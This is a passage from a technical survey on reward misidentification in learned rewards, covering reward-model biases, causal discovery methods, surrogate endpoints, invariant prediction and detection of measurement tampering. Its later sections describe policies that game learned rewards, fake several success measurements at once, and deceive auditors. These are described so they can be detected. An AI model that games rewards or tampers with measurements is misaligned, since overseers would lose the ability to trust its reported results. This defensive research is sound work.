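*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of the problem in rewards learned from comparisons. The researchers used simulated robots in three tasks with known true rewards: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated behavior of varying quality by mixing an expert policy with random actions, and used the true reward to label which of two examples was better. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 such comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

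| Task | Learned reward: accuracy on test comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The unsuccessful policies earned more learned reward than the successful ones, so training had not failed. In Reacher, a policy that folds the arm and spins very fast earned a learned reward of 45.0, while the policy that reaches for the target earned only 3.4.

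The spinning came from a correlation in the training data. States with high angular velocity had a slightly higher true reward, and the learned reward gave angular velocity a small positive weight. Even this small weight was enough to cause spinning, because a policy can spin far faster than anything in the data. All the labels came from the true reward, so a rater's preference for spinning cannot explain the behavior.

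In the feeding task, the learned reward failed for a different reason. It used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. Distance does affect the true reward, so it is not merely a correlated cue. The failure is close to an unexercised pathway, because successful feeding almost always approached the mouth from the front and the comparisons contained too little behavior behind the head to correct the mistake.

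More data helped some tasks more than others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7 to 43.7 and then 60.3 percent, but success in itch scratching never exceeded 1.3 percent. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly right with the larger datasets.

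Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. They first removed distractors, the inputs that do not affect the true reward. In Reacher, these include joint angles and angular velocities. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, as expected if the main error concerned distance.

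They also simulated four imperfect raters. One sometimes chose the worse of two similar examples, one gave less weight to early events, one skipped pairs in which both examples were poor, and one flipped 10 percent of its answers. Policies did much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. The rater that confused similar examples mislabeled fewer than 3 percent of the comparisons, and the damage was greatest when distractors were present. Random errors seem to make a model more likely to use a cue that is already there.

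EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions, shows why ordinary validation misses this. In the Feeding task with distractors, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the states reached during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the training data, performance got worse.

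Finally, they hid some of the variables that the labels depended on. In Feeding, a reward model that could not observe the food produced a policy that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent when the reward model had full information, a higher figure than in the main experiment. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task. Spilled food resembles an unscored effect, but the labels did penalize it, so the reward model needed better input rather than better raters.

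### Five biases in recent reward models

Language tasks lack the short list of inputs and the known true reward that robot tasks have, so *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with known answers and varies one property of the response at a time. It tests five reward models. Three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI are close to the state of the art. The fifth is an older, much weaker model built on the language model DeBERTa.

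For *length*, they had a language model write correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and then expand the correct ones to 477 words. They counted how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. For *overconfidence*, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell. For *sycophancy*, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

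| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Loss from hedging | Favors the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

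The older model favors length, but the four newer ones penalize it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected.

*Answer order* also affected accuracy. When the correct option in multiple-choice math questions moved between positions A and D, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. To measure *model style*, the researchers calculated how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation was weak on average, around 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 for one pair of models. Based on the squared correlations, style was associated with roughly 1 percent of the variation in reward ranks on average and roughly 14 percent for that pair.

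The researchers then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers h, its internal representation, from which the last layer computes the score. They averaged h over responses with a property, such as hedging, subtracted the average over matching responses without it, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

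h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the last layer computes the score as w · h, the correction changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). This removes exactly what the direction p contributed to the score, which is zero if the score does not depend on p.

Length and overconfidence yielded to this treatment. Accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent for the AllenAI model and from 71.0 to 81.4 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be significant. The average loss from hedging fell to within four points of zero for every model. Order effects yielded only in part. DeBERTa's deviation of 27.7 points fell to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1 percent before the corrections and 69.3 percent with the length, order and hedging corrections combined. (Whether removing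 one bias strengthens another is a separate problem.)

The correction did not work for sycophancy. On one benchmark, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. The bias and the useful signal appear to share a direction within the model. Fein and colleagues report no correction for model style, which they consider too entangled with content for a single direction to capture.

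These experiments show what affects R, but they involve no raters, so they cannot by themselves distinguish correlated cues from rater biases. For sycophancy, the earlier finding that agreement with the user predicts people's choices suggests a rater bias, at least in part. The penalty for length is harder to classify. Raters may well prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but a rater who checked the math would not choose a wrong solution because it was short. Hedging could be either, since raters may dislike it or may have seen it more often in wrong answers. Order effects are unlikely to come from raters' preferences, because developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. Language models that generate text are also sensitive to the order of options, which suggests that the effect may come from the underlying language model.

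### Biases inherited from pretraining

A reward model is built on a language model that has already been trained on a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined what the reward model keeps from that earlier training. The study compared ten leading reward models based on either Llama, Meta's family of language models, or Gemma, Google's. It used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score every word in two psychological word lists as an answer. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

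Different training data could have caused this, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A pair of reward models trained by another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves abilities of the original language model. The same contrast appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any preference training.

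If two reward models learned from the same ratings, the raters cannot be the cause of a difference between them. The causal graph therefore needs another node, the base model, with an arrow into R and none into A. At least one of the two reward models gives the words "love" and "freedom" a weight that approval does not justify. The experiment does not show which one, because nobody asked the raters which word they preferred. This kind of bias can also arise without a correlation in the preference data, so an analyst could search the comparisons for its source and find nothing.

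### Memorizing the source of the data

Some shortcuts come from the way developers collect comparisons. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of a dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. They define memorization as the average probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice when the comparison was in the training data, minus the average when it was absent. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, memorization is 0.5. A high value suggests that the model's general rules predict the wrong choice and that it has learned the comparison as an exception.

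In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of memorization. The reward model gave systematically higher scores to some language models, and had to memorize cases in which a person preferred a response from one of the others. The reward model never saw the language models' names, so it must have relied on differences in their writing. As in the running example, the source S produces both style and quality. People also tended to prefer the language models with high scores. Style may be only a correlated cue for better answers, or raters may like the style itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require ratings of the same content in different styles.

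The reward model showed a similar pattern with length. It predicted people's choices well when they picked the longer or more complex response, but had to memorize many of the cases in which they picked a brief one, sometimes a single word. This may partly reflect a rater bias, since people's choices correlate with length, but the model favored longer responses even when people had chosen shorter ones.

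The other dataset, Community Alignment, contains responses from only one language model, so the source of a response could not serve as a cue. Much of the memorization in this dataset involved users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, though they did not differ from other users in their English or in the topics they discussed. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward model had detected the wave through these users' prompts and preferences. Unlike the correlated cues and rater biases discussed so far, the wave is a property of the person asking, so a policy cannot change it by rewriting an answer.

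The researchers describe all these results as associations, not causal estimates. They trained the reward model for three passes over the data, although it performed best on held-out comparisons after one, so a reward model in ordinary use may memorize less. Their main experiments used a small one-billion-parameter model, but a shorter run with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

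## Causal discovery from recorded data

Knowing which variables are associated and which are independent can rule out many causal explanations, although a single association, such as the one between writing style and memorization, does not show what causes what. Four variables allow 543 possible causal graphs, and in the running example the independences among quality, length, approval and outcome rule out all but two.

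The best-known way to find those two is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes its steps, which are simple enough to follow by hand.

### The PC algorithm by hand

Suppose a log records Q, L, A and V and is large enough that sampling error does not matter. PC begins by joining each of the six pairs of variables with an undirected edge. It then deletes an edge if its two variables are independent, either unconditionally or with some of the other variables held fixed. It tries small sets of fixed variables before larger ones.

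| Edge | Held fixed | What the log shows | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q – L | nothing | Half of the answers are good, whether short or long | deleted |
| L – V | nothing | Short and long answers both solve 50% of problems | deleted |
| A – V | nothing | 28% solved after a thumbs down, 68% after a thumbs up | kept for now |
| A – V | Q | Good answers solve 90% and poor ones 10%, whatever the rating | deleted |
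| Q – A | L | Quality raises approval by 50 points at either length | kept |
| L – A | Q | Length raises approval by 20 points at either quality | kept |
| Q – V | A | Good answers solve 90% and poor ones 10%, whatever the rating | kept |

No other test removes an edge, so the result is the chain L – A – Q – V, which statisticians call the skeleton.

PC next identifies colliders. Length and quality each share an edge with approval but not with each other, and PC found them independent without holding approval fixed. If approval were a mediator or common cause of the two, they would have been dependent until PC held it fixed. Approval must therefore be a collider, L → A ← Q. Q is not a collider between A and V, because those two became independent only when PC held Q fixed.

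PC then directs some of the remaining edges by ruling out further colliders. If an arrow already pointed into Q from a variable with no edge to V, the edge Q – V would have to point away from Q. No arrow points into Q here, so the edge stays undirected. The graphs with Q → V and V → Q imply the same independences, so they are *Markov equivalent*, and we could not tell them apart with a larger log of the same kind. We can tell them apart by time order, since the model writes an answer before the user can solve anything with it.

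The finished graph shows the rater bias, because length has an edge to approval and none to the outcome.

Without the V column, PC finds that quality and length are independent and that each predicts approval, so it returns Q → A ← L. Quality has the larger effect on approval, but the size of an effect does not show whether users benefit from it. If the columns were named X₁ and X₂, an analyst could not tell from these results which one was the bias.

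### What the assumptions mean for a reward log

*Comparing Causal Bayesian Networks Estimated from Data* notes that discovering causal relationships from observational data generally requires assumptions. PC makes three main ones and also assumes that the rows of the log are independent draws from one distribution. This last assumption fails if a company retrains its model on the ratings while the log is still growing.

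The *causal Markov* assumption is that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are known. In the running example, someone who knows an answer's quality and length learns nothing more about its rating from the source model or the bullets.

*Faithfulness*, the converse, requires every independence in the data to come from the graph rather than from a coincidence of numbers. The example with instructions and facts violates it, because length helped on half of the questions as much as it hurt on the other half, so L and V were independent overall. PC would delete the edge L – V in its first round and never test it again, even if the log recorded the type of question. A preference for length that is right half of the time would then look like a pure bias in the output.

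The learned reward breaks faithfulness for a different reason, since it is a fixed function of the text. If each of the eight combinations of quality, length and bullets gets its own score, holding R fixed also fixes Q and L. Neither can then vary with approval, so PC deletes both of their edges to A. It later deletes the edge between A and R, because R adds no information about A once Q and L are fixed, and the resulting graph shows no causes of approval. It is better to leave R out of the search and study the reward model directly.

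*Causal sufficiency*, which *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* defines as the absence of unobserved common causes, is the assumption that most often fails in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example for preference data. Medical experts ask more specialized questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other users do. If the log does not record expertise, jargon and approval will be associated partly because expertise affects both.

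An imperfect measure of quality has the same effect. Suppose the log records quality only through a label that is right 80 percent of the time. Among answers labeled good, 83 percent of those with a thumbs up solved the problem, compared with 53 percent of the others, so PC keeps the edge A – V. Since length is independent of V but not of A, the algorithm makes A a collider between length and V and draws V → A. True quality, which the log omits, causes both the thumbs up and the solved problem, but an analyst reading this graph would conclude that raters respond to solved problems.

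### Allowing for hidden causes

The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. It deletes edges much as PC does, with some additional tests, but does not assume that each remaining edge points in one direction. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies FCI to ratings and explains the marks it places separately at each end of an edge. A circle marks an end that the independences do not determine.

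| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y (they may share a hidden cause too) |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and a hidden variable affects both |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X. Either X causes Y, or a hidden variable affects both, or both are true |
| X o–o Y | The data determine neither end |

In the example with the unreliable quality label, FCI returns V o→ A where PC returned V → A. FCI's edge is less informative but correct.

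Sometimes FCI can establish that a hidden cause exists. Suppose the log does not record quality at all, but does record whether the user's software is out of date (D), which can make a good fix fail. Users rate an answer before trying it, so D does not affect approval. Length predicts approval, approval predicts the outcome, and D predicts the outcome, but L is independent of V and D is independent of A. By the collider rule, the edge between A and V needs an arrowhead at A, because L and V are independent. It also needs one at V, because A and D are independent. The output is

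L o→ A ↔ V ←o D

and A ↔ V correctly indicates that some unrecorded variable drives both approval and the outcome. Glymour and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a graph of the same shape.

The rater bias is still partly visible, since length connects to approval and not to V. But the circle next to L means that length may have no effect on raters. Perhaps the two are linked because a certain kind of user both asks questions that need long answers and approves of most answers.

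### Direction from scores and from noise

Score-based methods search for the graph that best fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no edges, adds the ones that most improve the score, and then removes any that no longer help. It avoids errors from individual conditional independence tests because it doesn't run them, but like PC it assumes no hidden common causes. It also leaves Q – V undirected, because Markov equivalent graphs get the same score.

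Directing that edge without knowing the time order requires an assumption about the form of the effects. Noise-based methods assume that an effect is some function of its causes plus noise that is independent of them. Suppose a quality grade X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a satisfaction score is Y = X + E, where E is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever X is. The uncertainty about Y is then the same for both grades, but the uncertainty about X depends on Y. A score of 0 or 2 determines the grade, while a score of 1 leaves both grades equally likely. The noise is independent of the predictor only in the direction from X to Y, so X must be the cause.

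When effects are linear and noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), both causal directions between two variables fit the data equally well. LiNGAM therefore assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, as *A hybrid constrained continuous optimization approach for optimal causal discovery* explains. Its standard form also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. A thumbs up or down is not a linear function of its causes plus independent noise, so the method suits graded ratings better than the yes-or-no records in most logs. Data from several environments can also help determine the direction of some effects.

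### Does behavior predict the outcome at equal reward?

A developer who only wants to know whether the reward leaves something out does not need the whole graph. It is enough to test whether a feature X of the behavior still predicts the outcome among answers with the same reward:

V ⫫ X | R

where ⫫ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". If the independence fails, something connects X to the outcome that the reward does not account for. Here are the results for the running example, with approval itself as the reward:

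| Feature, from absent to present | Solved, all answers | Solved, thumbs up | Solved, thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality Q | 10% → 90% | 10% → 90% | 10% → 90% |
| Length L | 50% → 50% | 72% → 65% | 32% → 21% |
| Formatting F | 36% → 64% | 55% → 78% | 19% → 40% |

Every feature fails the test, so the sign of the difference is more useful than the mere fact of failure. At equal approval, long answers solve fewer problems than short ones, which means that raters gave them credit for their length. Good answers solve more problems than poor ones with the same rating, which means that approval gives quality too little credit. Almost any noisy reward will fail in this way. The difference for bullets disappears if one also holds the source fixed. (If nobody recorded the source, it would look like a real pathway.)

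An unscored effect also fails the test. Suppose one answer in five includes the command that turns off backups, independently of everything else, and the command halves the chance that the user's problem gets solved. Among approved answers, the success rate is then 68 percent without the command and 34 percent with it. Both length and the command now predict worse outcomes at equal approval, but only the command predicts worse outcomes across all answers. The first column of the table can therefore distinguish a rater bias from an unscored effect.

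The test comes from medicine, where trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumor shrinkage, because the outcome that matters takes too long to observe. Under a criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, a surrogate is good enough if the treatment and the primary outcome are independent given the surrogate. In *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) call this the first operational criterion of its kind. They show why medicine needed one with cases such as the drug Tambocor, which suppressed irregular heartbeats but to which one account attributes more than 50,000 deaths.

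Later critics found Prentice's criterion insufficient, because a surrogate can satisfy it even when the treatment changes the outcomes of individual patients whose surrogate it does not change. A stricter criterion requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The surrogate must then be a step on the way to the outcome, like lower blood pressure. User approval could never meet this criterion, since a thumbs up does not solve the user's problem. A reward for getting users to try a suggested fix comes closer.

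Even a surrogate that carries the whole effect can mislead. In an example that Yin and colleagues take from earlier work, a heart drug improves the surrogate by 62 percentage points on average, and improving the surrogate raises survival by 30 points on average. Multiplying the two suggests a gain of about 19 points, but the drug lowers survival by 5. There are two kinds of patient:

| Patients | Share | Drug's effect on surrogate | Surrogate's effect on survival |
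|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 30% | −19 points | +98 points |
| Second kind | 70% | +97 points | +1 point |

The drug has its good effect in patients who gain little from that effect. A policy could similarly get many more users to try a fix on easy questions, where they would have found the answer anyway, and slightly fewer to try one on hard questions.

Yin and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out without data on the kind of patient. The surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold calculated from earlier data on the old treatment and from surrogate results on the new one. In the heart example the threshold is 37 points, so an effect of 30 is too small to rule out harm.

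### Getting variables out of text

All of these methods start from a table with one column per variable, but a reward log contains text, so someone has to decide which features of an answer become columns. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that some set of features captures everything in the text that affects a rater. They point out that if two features always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects.

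The closest existing method to what a reward log would need is COAT, which Liu and colleagues developed for product reviews. It works in rounds:

1. A language model reads a few reviews, grouped by rating, and proposes factors that might explain the differences, such as the size or smell of an apple. Each factor comes with a rule for assigning the values 1, 0 and −1.
2. A second language model applies the rules to every review, which produces the table.
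3. FCI, or another discovery algorithm, finds which factors still predict the rating when the others are known.
4. The method clusters the reviews by these factors, picks the cluster in which the rating is hardest to predict, and shows examples from it to the first model, which proposes new factors.

The rounds continue until they add nothing or reach a set limit. The goal is to find the rating's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of factors that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about the rating. COAT could in principle have proposed "mentions goblins" as a factor without anyone thinking of it first, if it were given answers with thumbs ratings instead of reviews with star ratings.

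The causal order would be clearer in reward data than in reviews, because a rater sees the answer before rating it, while a review and its stars both express the customer's opinion and neither clearly comes first. But approval's blanket in the running example includes both quality and length, and it doesn't show which one helps the user. A later version of COAT accepts several recorded variables as targets, so a company that had outcomes could supply both A and V. Mislabeling is also a risk. The quality label that was right 80 percent of the time caused PC to produce a false arrow, and a language model judging correctness may be no more accurate on hard questions.

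More columns also make the statistics harder. With 20 variables, PC can run 172 tests on a single edge while holding at most two other variables fixed. It deletes the edge the first time a test fails to detect a dependence, so a missed dependence looks like a finding of no influence. In a log of 100 answers, a standard test at the 5 percent level would miss the 20-point effect of length on approval almost half of the time. Detecting a 2-point bias four times out of five takes about 20,000 answers. Glymour and colleagues note that, under faithfulness alone, such searches come with no error probabilities for a finite sample and no confidence intervals for the graph. Computing time is a smaller problem, because PC can handle tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse and the tests are simple.

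### Discovery on reward data

Very little work has applied causal discovery to rewards, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to run PC, FCI, GES or LiNGAM on a log of responses, ratings and outcomes. Most research on causal reward models assumes a causal graph instead of learning one from data. For example, *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) attributes reward hacking in step-by-step reasoning to features that influence both what the model writes and how the reward model scores it, and adjusts for them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also start with graphs drawn by hand.

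One study, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), comes close to causal discovery. The researchers had a language model score each problem in MATH, a well-checked set of math questions, on whether the question is sound and its answer correct, and on whether it tests the intended skill. They assumed every problem deserved full marks, so they treated any systematic variation in the scores as bias. Both sets of scores correlated with the problem's difficulty, its length, and the length of the judge's written reasoning. When the researchers held the length of the reasoning fixed, the other two correlations were no longer significant, and the same happened with a second judge. They infer that harder problems are longer, longer problems draw longer analyses, and longer analyses change the score.

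This is the reasoning behind PC, carried out by hand on a few variables. The chain is plausible, since a problem's difficulty precedes any judgment of it. But a correlation that is no longer significant may only have become too small to detect. A hidden cause would also fit, because a judge confused by a problem may both write more and score it wrongly. Yuan and colleagues correct the scores by regressing on reasoning length. If confusion is the real cause, making the judge write less would not make it more accurate.

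Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, learn hidden variables from the text and prove when one can recover the trustworthy ones. Their method recovers a set of numbers that carries the same information as those variables, but no causal arrows among them. In one version, the developer names a suspicious attribute, such as length, and the method keeps only what is independent of it. This works for length in the running example but would fail badly for bullets, because quality is associated with bullets in the log and the method would discard quality too.

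Another version compares raters and needs no named attribute. It keeps what their judgments share, assuming that all raters care about the features that matter and that no irrelevant feature sways all of them. Ng and colleagues state that a spurious factor that every rater uses would be indistinguishable from a true cause. For example, length would be such a factor if all raters liked long answers.

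### Several measurements of an unseen outcome

When V is missing, a developer may still have several imperfect measurements of it. For the user with a computer problem, these could be whether the user reports success, whether the user asks the same question again, and whether the error still appears in the software's records. All three depend on V, so they normally agree. But a policy can also influence each one directly, for instance by hiding the error message without fixing the fault. If the user then asks the same question again, the measurements disagree, which is evidence of a pathway that bypasses V.

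Suppose a policy that has failed to solve the problem tries to fake all three measurements and succeeds at each independently with probability 0.8. It fakes all three in 51 percent of cases. In another 48 percent of cases it fakes only one or two, which leaves a visible inconsistency. These failed attempts can help a classifier recognize the successful ones, provided failed and successful attempts look alike to the classifier.

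In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets to test this idea. Each has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements are always correct, and an *untrusted* part, in which they sometimes all indicate success although the outcome was bad. In the simplest dataset, short programs let a robber and a protector act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three printed checks measure the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a description of the vault. A robber can take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, and other code can make the vault always report a high shine. Of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, 10 percent pass all three checks with the diamond gone, and 15 percent pass only some.

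The most successful technique trains a language model to predict the measurements, then trains a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to separate the inconsistent untrusted cases from the trusted ones. It then applies this classifier to cases where every measurement is positive. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the technique and obtained 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on a dataset of stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors. The original scores were 0.95 and 0.86.

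Results were much worse on the dataset closest to current practice, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes all its test cases is correct. None of the techniques came close to a classifier trained on the true answers. The language models had trouble predicting the test results, and a wrong program that fails one test leaves no strong sign of tampering.

ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, does not use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted data, then pushes them to disagree confidently on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. One should end up tracking the diamond and the other the checks. ACE scored within a point of the best technique on the diamonds, and somewhat worse on the stories but well above simple baselines. It could help against a policy skilled enough to leave no failed attempts. But the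 developer has to guess a minimum for how often the two concepts differ, and the classifiers may learn some unrelated difference instead.

Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses a small trusted set to measure how well normal cases explain a model's behavior on a new input. It describes work on this specific problem as rare and treats backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model, as a convenient testbed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* uses a causal graph to distinguish a false reading from a real change. A measurement fault changes only the recorded value, while a change in the underlying variable can also alter everything downstream of it. A developer who suspects that users' reports of success are false could therefore check something that depends on V and that the policy cannot reach,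 such as whether the user's computer still works a month later.

Several measurements do not help if they share a bias. For example, three panels of raters who all like long answers will agree with one another. A critical comment on the forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that nobody can construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. Computer repair may be an exception because the machine keeps its own records, but advice about a career or a marriage leaves far less to measure.

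## Invariant prediction and invariant risk minimization

A correlation that changes between parts of a dataset is probably not a direct causal link. In the running example, raters approve good short answers 70 percent of the time whichever model wrote them, because they judge both models' answers in the same way. They approve bulleted answers 70 percent of the time if the newer model wrote them but 40 percent if the older one did, because the link between bullets and approval depends on how each model writes.

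An environment is a part of the data collected under distinct conditions, here the answers of one model. In general, the direct causes of a variable predict it in the same way in every environment, provided that the environments do not change the variable's own mechanism. Correlated cues and effects of the variable may predict it differently in different environments. One can therefore look for causes by searching for predictors that work the same way in every environment.

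### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this principle into a method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It has two steps:

1. For every subset of the candidate features, test whether the target has the same distribution, given those features, in every environment.
2. Report the features that all the accepted subsets have in common.

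With approval as the target and the two source models as environments, a large log gives these results:

| Features held fixed | Approval, newer model | Approval, older model | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | rejected |
| Formatting | 70% with or without bullets | 40% with or without bullets | rejected |
| Length, with or without formatting | 60% short, 80% long | 30% short, 50% long | rejected |
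| Quality, with or without formatting | 30% poor, 80% good | 30% poor, 80% good | accepted |
| Quality and length, with or without formatting | 20% to 90% | the same four rates | accepted |

The accepted subsets have only quality in common, so ICP reports quality and omits length, although length affects approval too. Both models write long answers half of the time, so ignoring length makes no difference to the comparison. Now suppose that the newer model wrote long answers 80 percent of the time and the older one 20 percent. Good answers would then receive approval 86 percent of the time from the newer model and 74 percent from the older, and quality alone would fail the test. ICP would report both quality and length. (It would include length because raters respond to it, whether or not they should.)

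With real data, the comparison needs a statistical test. In one version, Peters and colleagues fit a single linear regression to all the data and test whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, then

P(reported features ⊆ true direct causes) ≥ 1 − α

The true set of causes is one of the subsets ICP tests, and it passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the features common to all accepted subsets must lie within it, whatever the test results for the other subsets. Accepting too many of those only shortens the list of features ICP returns. With α = 0.05, ICP therefore returns a feature that is not a cause at most 5 percent of the time. The search algorithms of the previous section lack this kind of error control. ICP also does not require faithfulness, but its main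 version assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and the features.

However, the method may report no causes, and with only one environment it reports none, apart from occasional test errors. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to create environments by splitting a log on any variable that the target does not affect, such as the date of the question. Splitting by whether an answer later appeared on a list of top-rated answers would be unsafe, because nearly every answer on the list would have approval, whatever its quality, and the true causes would then fail the test.

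Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that if the environments are diverse enough, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the target and none of its effects. These subsets can include harmless extras like formatting, but the smallest contains only the direct causes. To be diverse enough, the environments must meet two conditions, which can fail separately. Leaving out any direct cause must produce a visible difference between environments, and so must including any effect of the target. In the table, length violates the first condition. Patel also finds that two natural designs for a flexible, nonlinear invariance test wrongly rejected invariant subsets 49 and 100 percent of the time, at a nominal error rate of 5 percent. ICP's guarantee does not hold under such a test, because it depends on the true causes passing.

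ICP also has to consider every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes several more recent methods that search differently, including NegDRO (2024), which solves a minimax problem, and Bayesian invariant prediction (2025), which gives each feature a hidden on-off indicator. These methods still need a table of features.

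### A cause, an effect and changing noise

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a version that could learn its own features from raw inputs such as pixels. Their first example has just three variables, in the chain X₁ → Y → X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y. In one training environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. Linear regression gives these coefficients:

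| Predictors | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. In the joint regression, the weight on X₂ is σ²/(σ² + 1). This weight rises with σ² because X₂ is Y plus noise of fixed variance, while X₁ predicts Y less precisely as the noise in Y grows.

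Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data and minimizes the average error. With equal amounts of data from both environments, it produces the rule 0.0625X₁ + 0.9375X₂. This rule's mean squared error is 0.92 in one environment and 0.96 in the other, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone. The pooled rule is far better on any data like the training data, but if someone sets X₂ to 100, its prediction moves by about 94 while Y does not change.

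ICP cannot find the causal rule here because the noise in Y differs between the environments. Even the errors of the correct regression have a variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other, so with enough data, ICP would reject all four subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the average of Y, given the features, be the same in every environment.

### From the objective to a penalty

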